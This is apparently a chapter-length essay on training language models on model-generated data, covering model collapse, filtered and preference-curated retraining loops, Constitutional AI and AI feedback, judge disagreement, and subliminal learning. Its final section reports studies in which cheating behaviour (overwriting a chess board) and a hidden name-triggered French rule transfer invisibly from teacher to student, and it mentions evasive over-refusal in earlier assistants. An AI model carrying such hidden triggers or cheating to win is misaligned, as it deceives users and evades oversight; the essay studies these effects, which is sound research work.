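Without any selection, repeated training on model output tends to cause model collapse, a loss of quality and variety. Much of this happens because rare outputs disappear. Suppose a model gives an unusual but sensible piece of advice once in 10,000 replies. A training set of 10,000 of its replies has about a 37 per cent chance of not including that advice. If it has none, the next model will give the advice even less often, and once the advice has disappeared, it has little chance of coming back. Each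 model also copies the previous one's mistakes and adds some of its own.

According to the review in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers have slowed or prevented collapse by keeping old data instead of replacing it, mixing in real data each round, and changing how they sample. Developers also routinely filter generated data, a step most of the early theory left out.

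### How good the selection has to be

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) worked out when an imperfect filter is enough. In their setting, a model answers many yes-or-no questions and is wrong with probability $p$. A verifier keeps each correct answer with probability $\phi$ and each wrong one with probability $\psi$. A new model then trains on the kept answers.

Of all the answers, a fraction $(1-p)\phi$ are correct and kept, and $p\psi$ are wrong and kept. The correct ones are in the majority when

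$$p < p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

Feng and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier and a broad family of simple data distributions. As the amount of data grows without limit, the new model's accuracy approaches 100% if $p$ is below $p_\star$ and 0% if $p$ is above it.

For example, suppose the generator is wrong 60 per cent of the time and the verifier keeps 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. Then $p_\star$ is 0.75, and two thirds of the surviving answers are correct. If the verifier keeps 70 per cent of the wrong answers, $p_\star$ falls to 0.56, below the generator's error rate, and the new model learns the opposite of the truth. So a mediocre verifier can make up for a bad generator as long as the generator's error rate stays below $p_\star$, but above that threshold more data makes the new model worse.

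They then trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compute the eigenvalues of five-by-five matrices, which ordinary software can calculate exactly. After training on 200,000 correct examples, it came within 1 per cent of the right values on 20.2 per cent of new matrices. When it kept 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was that close 60.4 per cent of the time. But its own probabilities didn't reliably pick out the good candidates, since the one it rated most probable was that close only 19.2 per cent of the time.

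A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers from the original model did worse than the original, even though it saw 50 times as many examples. With a perfect verifier, the accuracy nearly doubled. Feng and colleagues also tried verifiers that let some wrong answers through, and the new model overtook the original once $p_\star$ reached about 0.65, which corresponds to keeping every right answer and about 54 per cent of the wrong ones. The simple theory ranked the verifiers correctly but put the threshold too high, at about 0.8.

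Their other experiment is closer to the problem of values, because a summary of a news article can be good or bad in many ways. They trained Meta's Llama-2 on an eighth of a large set of articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. A model trained on the eighth of these summaries that shared the most words with the human ones beat a model trained on the entire human set. Selection by the newer Llama-3, which wrote better summaries by the same measure, was about as good as picking at random. Selecting Llama-2's summaries by the probability it assigned them worked better, apparently because this favoured articles that were easy to learn from.

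So a developer can't assume a stronger model will be a better judge. Feng and colleagues recommend estimating $p_\star$ before training, but this requires a sample of answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. For the reply to the daughter, nobody can measure $p$, $\phi$ or $\psi$ without first deciding which replies are good.

### Repeated selection

The theorem of Feng and colleagues covers one round of generating, filtering and retraining. Yi and colleagues studied many rounds, using a model that fits a linear relationship in several dimensions with true parameters $\theta^\star$. The verifier has its own estimate of these parameters, $\theta_c$, and accepts a generated data point if it is close enough to the line predicted by $\theta_c$.

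Early rounds can help even if the verifier is somewhat wrong. A model fitted to a small sample has large random errors, and the filter removes many of them while adding some bias. But each round also pulls the model closer to the verifier's estimate, $\theta_c$. Yi and colleagues prove that, as long as the amount of filtered data keeps growing, the model converges to $\theta_c$ whatever the true parameters $\theta^\star$ are. A stricter filter speeds up convergence but doesn't change the limit. In a simulation with a biased verifier, the model ended up at the verifier's parameters after 60 rounds, not the true ones.

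A more realistic test used handwritten digits, with an image generator trained on only 500 real images and a verifier trained on up to 60,000. After 40 rounds of filtering and retraining with the best verifier, the generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 images scored 17.56. So most of what the verifier had learned reached the generator solely through decisions about which images to keep. With weaker verifiers, the improvement stopped early or reversed.

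These experiments have a truth to converge to or miss. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study the case where there are only preferences. The model produces $K$ samples, and a person picks sample $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r$ is the reward that describes their tastes. For two samples this is the same formula that reward models use. The next model learns to imitate the picks. When $K$ is very large, its probability of producing $x$ becomes

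$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}.$$

Each output's new probability is its old one times $e^{r(x)}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r}$ rises every round towards the highest value the original model could reach, and that its variance shrinks to zero, so the model eventually produces only outputs with the maximum reward. This holds for any $K$ of two or more, though convergence is slower when $K$ is small.

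If a model starts out giving two possible answers to a question equally often, and the favoured answer has a reward higher by $\ln 2$, each round doubles the odds of that answer, since $e^{\ln 2} = 2$. Over three rounds, the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and 8:1, and the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.67, 0.80 and 0.89. After ten rounds it is 0.999. If the person sees only two samples at a time, the first round raises the probability to 0.58 instead of 0.67, but the end point is the same.

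The same process turns a majority preference among raters into a nearly uniform output from the model. If 70 of 100 raters prefer the supportive reply to the daughter, the reward gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$. Starting from equal odds, the model gives the supportive reply 70 per cent of the time after one round, which matches the raters. After five rounds it does so 98.6 per cent of the time, although 30 per cent of the raters still prefer the other reply.

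Ferbach and colleagues show that, in the large-$K$ limit, $t$ rounds of selection and retraining give the same result as RLHF with a weight of $1/t$ on its penalty for drifting from the original model. Each further round therefore has the same effect as weakening that penalty, which the developer may not realise.

### When the judge is wrong

This mathematics holds whether or not the reward is correct. Suppose there are 100 two-answer questions like the one above, and the judge prefers the right answer by $\ln 2$ on 99 of them and the wrong answer by $\ln 2$ on the other.

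| Round | Probability of the judge's favourite | Average accuracy on all 100 questions | Accuracy on the misjudged question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.11 |

The model becomes confidently wrong on the misjudged question as quickly as it becomes confidently right on the other 99, and the judge's approval rises on all 100. A developer with an answer key could find the bad question in minutes, but without one, the average looks excellent and the failure looks like a success.

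In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found a real counterpart in mathematics. They trained a small model without an answer key, rewarding whichever answer it gave most often across many attempts. Each update again multiplies probabilities, with the majority answer gaining a constant factor. They prove that if the majority answer stays the same and training keeps raising its probability, the model ends up always giving that answer, whether or not it is correct.

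At first this worked about as well as training on the correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. He et al. tried five ways of rewarding a model's agreement with itself or its confidence, each with many settings, and nearly all eventually declined. Even the most stable version collapsed after about 1,000 training steps.

They also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding confidence. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred. On the other three, it changed two answers from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. Training on problems where the confident answer was mostly wrong could still correct the answers to two other problems, probably because it made the model more decisive in general, which helps wherever the model's most confident answer is correct. This also helps explain why Internal Coherence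 Maximization can work, and suggests that it will fail on questions where a model is confident and wrong.

Real judges are often a mixture of good and bad. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. They find that the honest users' average reward still rises if the saboteurs' preferences correlate positively with the honest ones across the model's outputs, which is reassuring about judges that are merely careless. If the correlation is negative, that rise is not guaranteed, and adding real data is not a sufficient defence. The correlation depends on what the model currently produces, so it can change during training. For example, a judge may reliably prefer polite advice to insults but, once the model stops producing insults, prefer flattering advice to honest advice.

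### Mixing in reference data

The usual protection against both collapse and runaway selection is to add a fixed set of reference data in every round, normally text or images from people. Ferbach and colleagues tested this with an image generator trained on photographs in ten categories. When they kept the images that a classifier was most confident about, without favouring any category, the categories became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some than others. When two thirds of the training data was real, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

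They also prove a limit on how far the model can drift from the reference data, but it applies only if the ratio of selected to reference data is below $1/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of outputs to choose from. Popular image generators offer four pictures at a time, so $K=4$ and more than three quarters of the training data would have to be reference data.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, drop the earlier assumption that the person's tastes stay the same. In each round, users pick the outputs they like, the model retrains on the picks, and the users' preferences then shift slightly towards what the model produces. Wei and colleagues cite some evidence that people do shift in this way, from an experiment in which people who wrote with a biased AI assistant changed their own opinions on the subject.

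With no reference data, the model can end up producing any one output exclusively, with users who have come to prefer it. An output that starts with a large enough advantage takes over permanently. In an experiment with the same ten categories, users who initially liked aeroplanes drove the share of aeroplanes from about 10 per cent to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds. Users who initially liked cats drove the model towards cats. In both cases, users at the end would be satisfied with the model, so asking them would not reveal that it could have turned out differently.

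With enough reference data, the system reaches the same end state from any starting point. When 90 per cent of each round's data came from the original photographs, the categories stayed close to equal whether users began by liking aeroplanes or cats. The experiment is better evidence for the 90 per cent figure than the proof is, because at the same strength of preference the proof's condition would allow less than one generated image in ten billion. The researchers acknowledge that this condition assumes the worst case.

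Less reference data can be enough if a developer chooses it carefully. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four categories to keep at least 8 per cent of the output. With half the data drawn evenly from all ten categories, all four fell short after 20 rounds. With a third of the data weighted towards what was needed, all four stayed above 8 per cent. This cost slightly more because the experiment assigned higher prices to images in those categories.

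However, someone had to choose the four categories and the 8 per cent. For advice to people in the daughter's position, a developer would have to decide which views about family duty the model should keep expressing, and how often. The reference data largely determines where the loop ends up, so it helps set the standard as well as serving as a safeguard. If the data consists of bad advice, the loop will keep the model close to bad advice.

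Developers also train on each other's output, which can reverse the effect of good selection. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) gives a small example in which a text model and an image model learn from each other. People select captions in a way that would gain the text model one unit of reward for each unit of selection if it were learning on its own. But the selection also changes a second feature of the captions. The image model responds to that feature, and its images feed back into the text model. Once the two models balance, the net effect is a loss of half a unit.

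This example is weaker than it looks, because with its numbers, repeated retraining would move the two models away from that balance point. In a larger, more convincing simulation, more selection for one model improved both when they influenced each other weakly. When the influence was strong, it still improved the first model but made the second worse. Zhang and colleagues also tested pairs of image models whose users preferred warm and cool colours, and pairs of small language models, and found that more human selection did not always improve alignment with the users' preferences.

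They prove that two such models settle into a stable state if both train on enough real data. Each model's final reward then differs from what it would earn with real data alone by at most an amount proportional to the synthetic share of the training data. This bound limits both the harm from a bad judge and the benefit from a good one.

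## Constitutional AI: preference labels written by a model

Many developers now have a model judge replies, following a method that the AI company Anthropic published in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022). The researchers wanted an assistant that turns down harmful requests and explains why. Anthropic's earlier assistant often just said that it couldn't answer, because the crowdworkers who compared its replies had rewarded evasion. So the researchers wrote a short list of principles, called the constitution, and had a model apply it.

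In the information argument above, the principles are part of the instructions $C$, and the judge is closely related to the model $M$. The labels' information about harmlessness comes either from a few sentences that people wrote or from what the judge learned in pretraining. How much comes from each depends heavily on the prompt.

### Revising a harmful answer

The process starts with an assistant that will help with nearly anything, because it was trained by RLHF on helpfulness alone, using comparisons that people labelled. Bai and colleagues gave it prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, including a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The assistant agreed and named an app to use.

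A program then drew one of 16 principles at random and added the matching request to the conversation. Here the request was to identify ways the assistant's last answer was harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. The assistant wrote that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The next request was to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and in the new version the assistant advised against the hacking for those two reasons.

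The program did this four times for each prompt, with a new principle each time. The results could be erratic. For a prompt asking how to steal from a grocery shop, the model already called stealing "unethical and illegal" in its second revision, but its third critique was that the answer should point out that theft is illegal. Its fourth critique, apparently prompted by a principle about young children, was that the talk of illegality was too intense, and the model removed it in the final revision.

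Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the first answers, and for large models, skipping the critique barely changed the harmlessness scores. They kept the critique step partly because it might make the model's reasoning more visible. That benefit is doubtful if a critique can be wrong without affecting the revision.

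They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the original prompts paired with the revised answers, leaving out the first answers and the critiques. The wifi example, for instance, trained the model to give the warning in its first answer. They also mixed in the helpful assistant's answers to ordinary prompts to keep the new model useful.

### Labelling pairs of answers

The fine-tuned model then wrote two replies to each harmful prompt. Suppose, for the wifi prompt, reply A refuses and explains why, while reply B also suggests asking the neighbour to share the password. A judge, usually a model that had only been pretrained, received the conversation, both replies and a principle drawn from a second list of 16. One principle was to choose the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.

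The program took the probabilities the judge assigned to answering "A" and "B" and rescaled them to add up to 1. If B got 0.8, the label was 0.8, which in the reward-model formula corresponds to a score gap of $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39. These graded labels worked much better than labels that recorded only the winner.

Bai and colleagues also tried having the judge reason in writing before it answered. The judge usually named a winner in its reasoning, which pushed the final probability close to 0 or 1, and an assistant trained on such labels gave more extreme replies. They got better results by limiting every probability to the range from 0.4 to 0.6. A label of 0.99 corresponds to a score gap of about 4.6 between the two replies, while the adjusted label of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of only 0.41. The adjusted label still records which reply won but almost nothing about how confident the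 judge was.

The researchers trained a reward model on a mix of the model's harmlessness labels and human helpfulness labels, then followed the usual RLHF procedure. When the wifi prompt came up again, the reward model scored the assistant's new reply, and neither a person nor the original judge read it.

| Ingredient | From people | From a model |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 16 for revising, 16 for judging | None |
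| Harmful prompts for revision and labelling | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Helpfulness comparisons | 135,296 | None |
| Harmlessness comparisons | None | 182,831 |
| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning | None | 965,442 |

No person labelled replies as harmful or harmless for this training, but people labelled all the helpfulness comparisons and wrote the principles, the worked examples in the judge's prompt and about a quarter of the harmful prompts.

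### How well the first version worked

Bai and colleagues tested the judge on 438 conversations, each with a better and a worse final reply. Models already scored well over 90 per cent on 221 older conversations, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle kinds of harm. The larger models were significantly more accurate when they reasoned before choosing, and averaging over five samples of reasoning improved accuracy slightly further. The best judges were almost as accurate as a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Anthropic's rankings served as the correct answers, so a high score means the judge agreed with the people who wrote the principles.

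The researchers then had crowdworkers talk to pairs of assistants and choose the better reply at each step. At a given level of helpfulness, the workers found the new assistant less harmful than one trained entirely on human labels, and it was almost never evasive.

However, this comparison changed both the source of the labels and what Anthropic was asking for. The older human labels came from workers who chose the less harmful reply, which probably favoured evasion. The workers in the new test had instructions to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, as Bai and colleagues point out. Part of the new assistant's advantage therefore came from the change in what Anthropic wanted. The method still deserves some credit for this, because a developer can rewrite a principle in a minute, while collecting new human labels takes much longer.

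With too much training, the assistant became harsh or added stock reassurance to most of its answers to harmful prompts, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it correctly said no, then told the user that they were worthy exactly as they were. The judge had presumably favoured warm replies, and reinforcement learning taught the assistant to produce warmth with stock phrases. The researchers noticed this by reading the replies. They rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, which seemed to help, although they report no measurement of the effect.

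### AI labels against human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made a cleaner comparison at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained small PaLM 2 models on either human labels or labels from the largest PaLM 2, and had people rate the results. Raters preferred the summaries written after AI feedback to the model's summaries from before this training 71 per cent of the time, and those written after human feedback 73 per cent of the time. For helpful conversation the figures were 63 and 64 per cent. Neither difference between AI and human feedback was statistically significant. Raters judged 88 per cent of replies to harmful prompts harmless after AI feedback, 76 per cent after human feedback and 64 per cent before either.

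The harmlessness result is surprising because the judge agreed with the human labels on only about 70 per cent of the pairs. If the human labels had been correct, training on the judge's labels should have produced a worse assistant. Many of the disagreements were probably mistakes by the human labellers, which would fit Lambert's rule that human labels are noisy.

On summaries, the best judge agreed with people 78 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 73 to 77 per cent of the time. The judge's figure is inflated because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human rater had been confident. Having the judge reason before answering raised agreement by just over one percentage point when the prompt was otherwise basic. Model size mattered much more, as the smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people only 62.7 per cent of the time. The order of the replies also affected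 small judges more, so the researchers ran every comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the results.

When the smallest judge labelled summaries for a model of its own size, raters preferred the trained model's summaries to the original's 68 per cent of the time. In another experiment, the judge and the model in training started from the same saved copy, and raters still preferred the trained version's conversation 66 per cent of the time. As with the self-generated labels in the previous section, the feedback must have brought out behaviour the model could already recognise but didn't reliably produce.

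Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that researchers were overestimating the benefit of AI feedback. Researchers at the time typically fine-tuned a model on answers written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then trained it on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. The second stage often improved the win rate by more than ten percentage points. But when Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers alone, the results were as good or better, and training on GPT-4's preferences afterwards added little or nothing.

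The test should have favoured preference training, because the model that supplied the preferences also graded the final answers, using the same prompt. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a weak model's samples may contain no excellent answers for the judge to reward. In their toy problem with 100 possible actions, a student starts with actions around the 40th percentile and a teacher acts around the 80th. The student does better by copying the teacher than by learning from perfectly accurate preferences over its own attempts.

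This is a good reason to doubt many of the early gains, but it applies less to Anthropic's experiment. There, models from the same series wrote both the revisions and the labels, and there was no stronger model to copy. Sharma and colleagues also studied general instruction-following, not harmlessness, and they warn against extending their result to human feedback. People often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, so their preferences may contain information that their answers lack.

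Since then, AI feedback has become routine. Lambert reports that academic studies find model-written preferences about as good as human ones, while leading developers still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage. Some recent methods send the hardest comparisons to people and the rest to a model.

Developers also increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a single prompt, usually by a model. In one of Lambert's examples, a user asks the model to act as a museum curator and suggest five obscure artefacts from different cultures. A judge can check almost mechanically that the answer lists five, but needs much more judgment to decide whether it conveys "a sense of intrigue and mystery". A rubric for the daughter's request could require the reply to ask whether she is safe. If it also required the reply to encourage reconciliation, the model that wrote the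 rubric would have decided that reconciliation was the better advice before the judge saw either reply.

### Giving the judge a reference answer

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, showed judges a good answer to each open-ended request along with the two replies, as a rough equivalent of an answer key.

They tested 11 judges on five sets of comparisons labelled by people. With a basic prompt, the judges matched the human choice 72.3 per cent of the time on average. This rose to 73.7 per cent with the researchers' own prompt, and to 79.1 per cent when that prompt included a reference answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Agreement between judges also rose, from 76.6 to 81.4 per cent.

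The reference helped little on its own. With an older prompt, judges scored 73.3 per cent when they wrote their own reference and 74.0 per cent when GPT-4o wrote it. Most of the improvement came from telling the judge in detail how to use the reference, for example to check facts against it. Weak judges gained the most. Meta's Llama-3-8B rose from 60.1 to 77.5 per cent, while the larger Llama-3.1-70B rose from 85.2 to 85.9. In a small additional study, references edited by people improved even the strongest judges.

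Shi and colleagues then used references in training. DeepSeek-V3 wrote answers to 60,000 prompts for about \$40. Llama-3-8B first learned to imitate these answers. It then wrote five replies of its own to each prompt, compared them in pairs with DeepSeek's answer as the reference, and trained on the best and worst. On AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of another GPT-4 model, its score rose from 25.0 to 53.9 after imitation and to 73.1 after the second stage. The score reached 67.5 when the second stage used no references.

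Most of the gain came from imitating a stronger model, much as Sharma and colleagues would have predicted. Using references in the judging added 5.6 points. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini wrote the references, the final score was only 44.4. References helped most clearly in coding and mathematics, where they can expose a definite mistake.

For the reply to the daughter, however, a judge given a reference written by GPT-4o would tend to choose whichever reply matched it, supportive or cautious. Shi and colleagues' prompt also discourages content that goes beyond the reference, so a reply could be marked down for asking her an important question that isn't in the reference. The judges would agree more often because they would all be following the same reference.

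In an earlier method, described in *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024), the judge first answers the user's question, guided by a principle as general as "best for humanity". It then criticises the other answers by comparing them with its own. This improved benchmark results, but the principle gives almost no guidance on any particular case, so nearly all of the standard comes from the judge.

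### What principles can settle

Supporters of Constitutional AI can reasonably say that it bases an assistant's behaviour on principles people have chosen and can inspect. Bai and colleagues point out that anyone can read 16 principles and object to one, which isn't possible with the overall effect of tens of thousands of preference labels. People outside Anthropic can also help write the principles, as about 1,000 American adults did in a later Anthropic project by proposing and voting on principles for a constitution.

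Supporters can also argue, with some truth, that a model applies a principle more consistently than a crowd does. But *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that when human or AI labellers rated replies separately and also compared them directly, the ratings and the comparison disagreed for 60 per cent of pairs. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review finding that most major RLHF papers don't report how often their human labellers agreed. So a model's inconsistency alone is a poor reason to prefer human labels.

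A more serious objection is that the principles often don't determine the label. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) distinguishes three cases. In a consensus, at least one principle favours a reply and none opposes it, so the labeller has nothing to decide. In a conflict, some principles favour one reply and some the other. In a case of indifference, no principle favours either. The labeller has to use discretion in the last two cases.

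People would nearly agree on how to answer the wifi prompt. Hacking the neighbour's wifi invades their privacy and is probably illegal. Three of the judging principles mention helpfulness, but always together with harmlessness, so they give little support to a reply that helps with the break-in. Most of the information in the label here comes from the constitution.

In the daughter's case, by contrast, neither reply is racist, toxic or illegal, so many of the principles don't help choose between them. One of the principles for revision is to say what a "thoughtful, empathetic, caring, sensitive friend or therapist" would say, but a friend might take her side while a therapist might first ask what happened. Of the 16 principles for judging, five favor politeness or friendliness in some form, and none mentions a person's right to make her own decisions.

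This has an odd effect on the labels. The program draws principles at random, so a value counts for more if more principles happen to mention it. Suppose that the five principles about politeness lead the judge to give the supportive reply a probability of 0.8, because it sounds warmer, and that the other 11 leave it at 0.5. The average label is then

$$\frac{5 \times 0.8 + 11 \times 0.5}{16} \approx 0.59,$$

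which gives the supportive reply a score advantage of about 0.38. Reinforcement learning can turn even a small advantage into a strong tendency. Nobody at Anthropic would have decided that politeness should settle whether to support an estrangement. The researchers chose the principles in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, and many of them overlap.

### How judges fill the gaps

Several experiments have measured how often judges disagree about the same text. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) had five models judge whether replies in real conversations complied with each of 56 rules from the constitution for Claude, Anthropic's assistant. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two, including a rule that the reply should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit",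 at least one dissented in more than 85 per cent.

The first figure is less alarming than it sounds. If each case had a correct verdict and each of the five judges independently missed it 13 per cent of the time, they would disagree in about half of all cases. The second figure is harder to explain this way, since it would take an error rate of nearly a third, and even five coin tosses would disagree only 94 per cent of the time. However, the researchers had turned instructions to choose the better of two replies into absolute requirements. It is often unclear whether a single answer about spreadsheets shows a desire for humanity's benefit, even if a judge could easily say which of two answers shows more.

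All five judges tended to read rules broadly, though the degree varied by model and by rule. Telling them how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose, usually reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules.

A longer document doesn't remove the problem. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's Model Spec, which is far more detailed than 16 sentences, with requests that set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph saying that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. Three leading models judged whether replies complied with the Spec, and any two of them agreed about 70 per cent of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance,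 was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement nearly half the time. Much of the disagreement arose because the models interpreted the same principles differently. The requests were deliberately difficult, so agreement on everyday ones is probably higher.

When the constitution doesn't settle a case, the judge's verdict depends on its own training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) provides direct evidence of this from reward models. It trained them on identical preference data with identical settings, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The resulting models still favoured systematically different values, in ways that matched the differences between the original models. A developer who switches to a new judge may therefore change the assistant's values without changing the constitution.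 Judges also tend to favour answers from their own family of models.

Courts manage with vague rules in every legal system, but He and colleagues point out that courts have ways to limit discretion. They follow earlier rulings, publish their reasons, and answer to higher courts. In Constitutional AI, the judge's decision on one pair doesn't bind it on the next, and there is no appeal. Adding rules of interpretation helps only up to a point. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's observation that such rules are themselves general and need interpreting too. The paper proposes adding human decisions on particular cases, drawn from varied cultures, to show what each principle means in practice.

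So I think "grounding" is the wrong word for what AI feedback does in hard cases. It can apply a clear human decision to hundreds of thousands of examples, which is valuable. But if people haven't made a decision about estranged parents, the judge's label can't reflect one, however consistent it is.

### Measuring success by preference

Most of the evidence that AI feedback works is itself made up of preference judgments. Bai et al. and Lee et al. used human raters, who are independent of the model that produced the labels but can share some of its weaknesses. Lee et al. found that human and AI feedback both made replies longer, which may have influenced the raters, although the improvement remained after they adjusted for length. Sharma et al. and Shi et al. used models to grade the final answers. If the grader and the model that produced the training labels both favour confident, well-organised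 advice, the win rate will rise whether or not the advice is good for the person who receives it.

Measuring compliance with a written standard avoids asking which reply someone prefers, but the result still depends on who judges compliance. Among the requests on which OpenAI's models differed most, Zhang and colleagues counted how often all five models' replies were problematic under the Spec. The share was 9.7 per cent by majority vote of the three judges and 49.4 per cent when any one judge's objection was enough, although the replies and the Spec were the same.

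## Errors shared by the writer, the judge and the student

A developer may use one model to write training replies, another to judge them and a third as the student. If all three come from the same series, a fault they share can pass through every stage undetected. Suppose a company's models all tend to favour reconciling families. The writer writes a reply that gently encourages keeping in touch with the mother, the judge scores that reply higher, and the student learns to give similar replies.

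A person who read enough of this data might notice the bias in the text, but some traits can pass between models without appearing there.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues named this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a teacher model that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the lists and used them to train a student, which started as the same model as the teacher but without the instruction about owls. After training, the student was more likely to say owls when asked for its favourite animal.

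*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with small open models. A typical prompt asked the teacher to continue "378, 232, 489, 550". The filter kept only answers made up of three-digit numbers and separators, and the student trained on 10,000 of these. The researchers then asked the student 50 questions about favourite animals, 100 times each. In one version, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent.

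The effect varies a lot between traits. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite colour 65 per cent of the time, but students of an owl-loving teacher named owls only 9 per cent of the time. Nief and colleagues found no effect for dolphins.

More worrying traits can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a chess game that a model can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. They altered a teacher's internal activity so that the teacher nearly always tried to cheat, then had it write 100,000 lists of numbers. Students trained on these lists tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, up from 10.9 per cent for the same model before training. Students of unaltered or randomly altered teachers tried to cheat in at most 7.3 per cent.

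In another of their experiments, the teacher answered in French only when the prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on the teacher's numbers answered in French to 23.5 per cent of prompts with a woman's name and never to prompts with a man's name or no name. Their training data contained no names or French.

These students mostly learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next number, which carry much more information than the numbers it chose. The French rule also transferred through the chosen numbers alone, but more weakly and with 50 times as much data. Dubiński and colleagues say their results show that such transfer is possible, and don't claim to know how often it happens in commercial training.

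### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Roughly, if a student starts from the same weights as the teacher did, one small training step towards imitating the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher's trait, whatever those outputs are about.

The argument is short if the student minimises squared error. Let the shared starting weights be $\theta_0$ and the teacher's weights $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let $J$ be the matrix that records how much each output on the training prompts changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about $J\delta$, and a student that takes a gradient step to close this gap moves its weights in the direction $J^\top J\delta$. The overlap between this direction and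 the teacher's change is

$$\delta \cdot (J^\top J\delta) = \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

So the student moves partly in the direction that gave the teacher its preference for owls, unless that change had no effect on the outputs. The prompts can be about numbers because a weight change that affects answers about owls usually also slightly affects answers about numbers. If the student starts from different weights, the gap between its outputs and the teacher's is no longer $J\delta$, so the guarantee no longer holds.

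The theorem covers only one small step, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) emphasises, while real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested many steps of training on a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to read digits. The student started from the same weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then read real digits correctly 55 per cent of the time on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

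The student's updates overlapped very little with the direction that improves digit reading, but the overlap was positive on 78 per cent of steps and it accumulated. When the researchers removed the overlapping part from each update, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, and the student still matched the meaningless outputs just as well. This worked as a defence, but the researchers needed correctly labelled digits to work out which part to remove. A developer who wanted to remove an unwanted view about family duty this way would need a set of correct answers about family duty.

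In language models, the student seems to learn a fairly simple internal change. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that telling a teacher to love an animal has much the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. The student learned a similar vector, and undoing that change removed more than half of its new preference. Different models represent the same concept differently, which would explain why one model's vector usually has little effect on another.

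### Limits and conflicting replications

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They trained their students with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. It also depended on the standing instructions at the start of the prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers with the instructions used in training did so in only 12.9 per cent without them.

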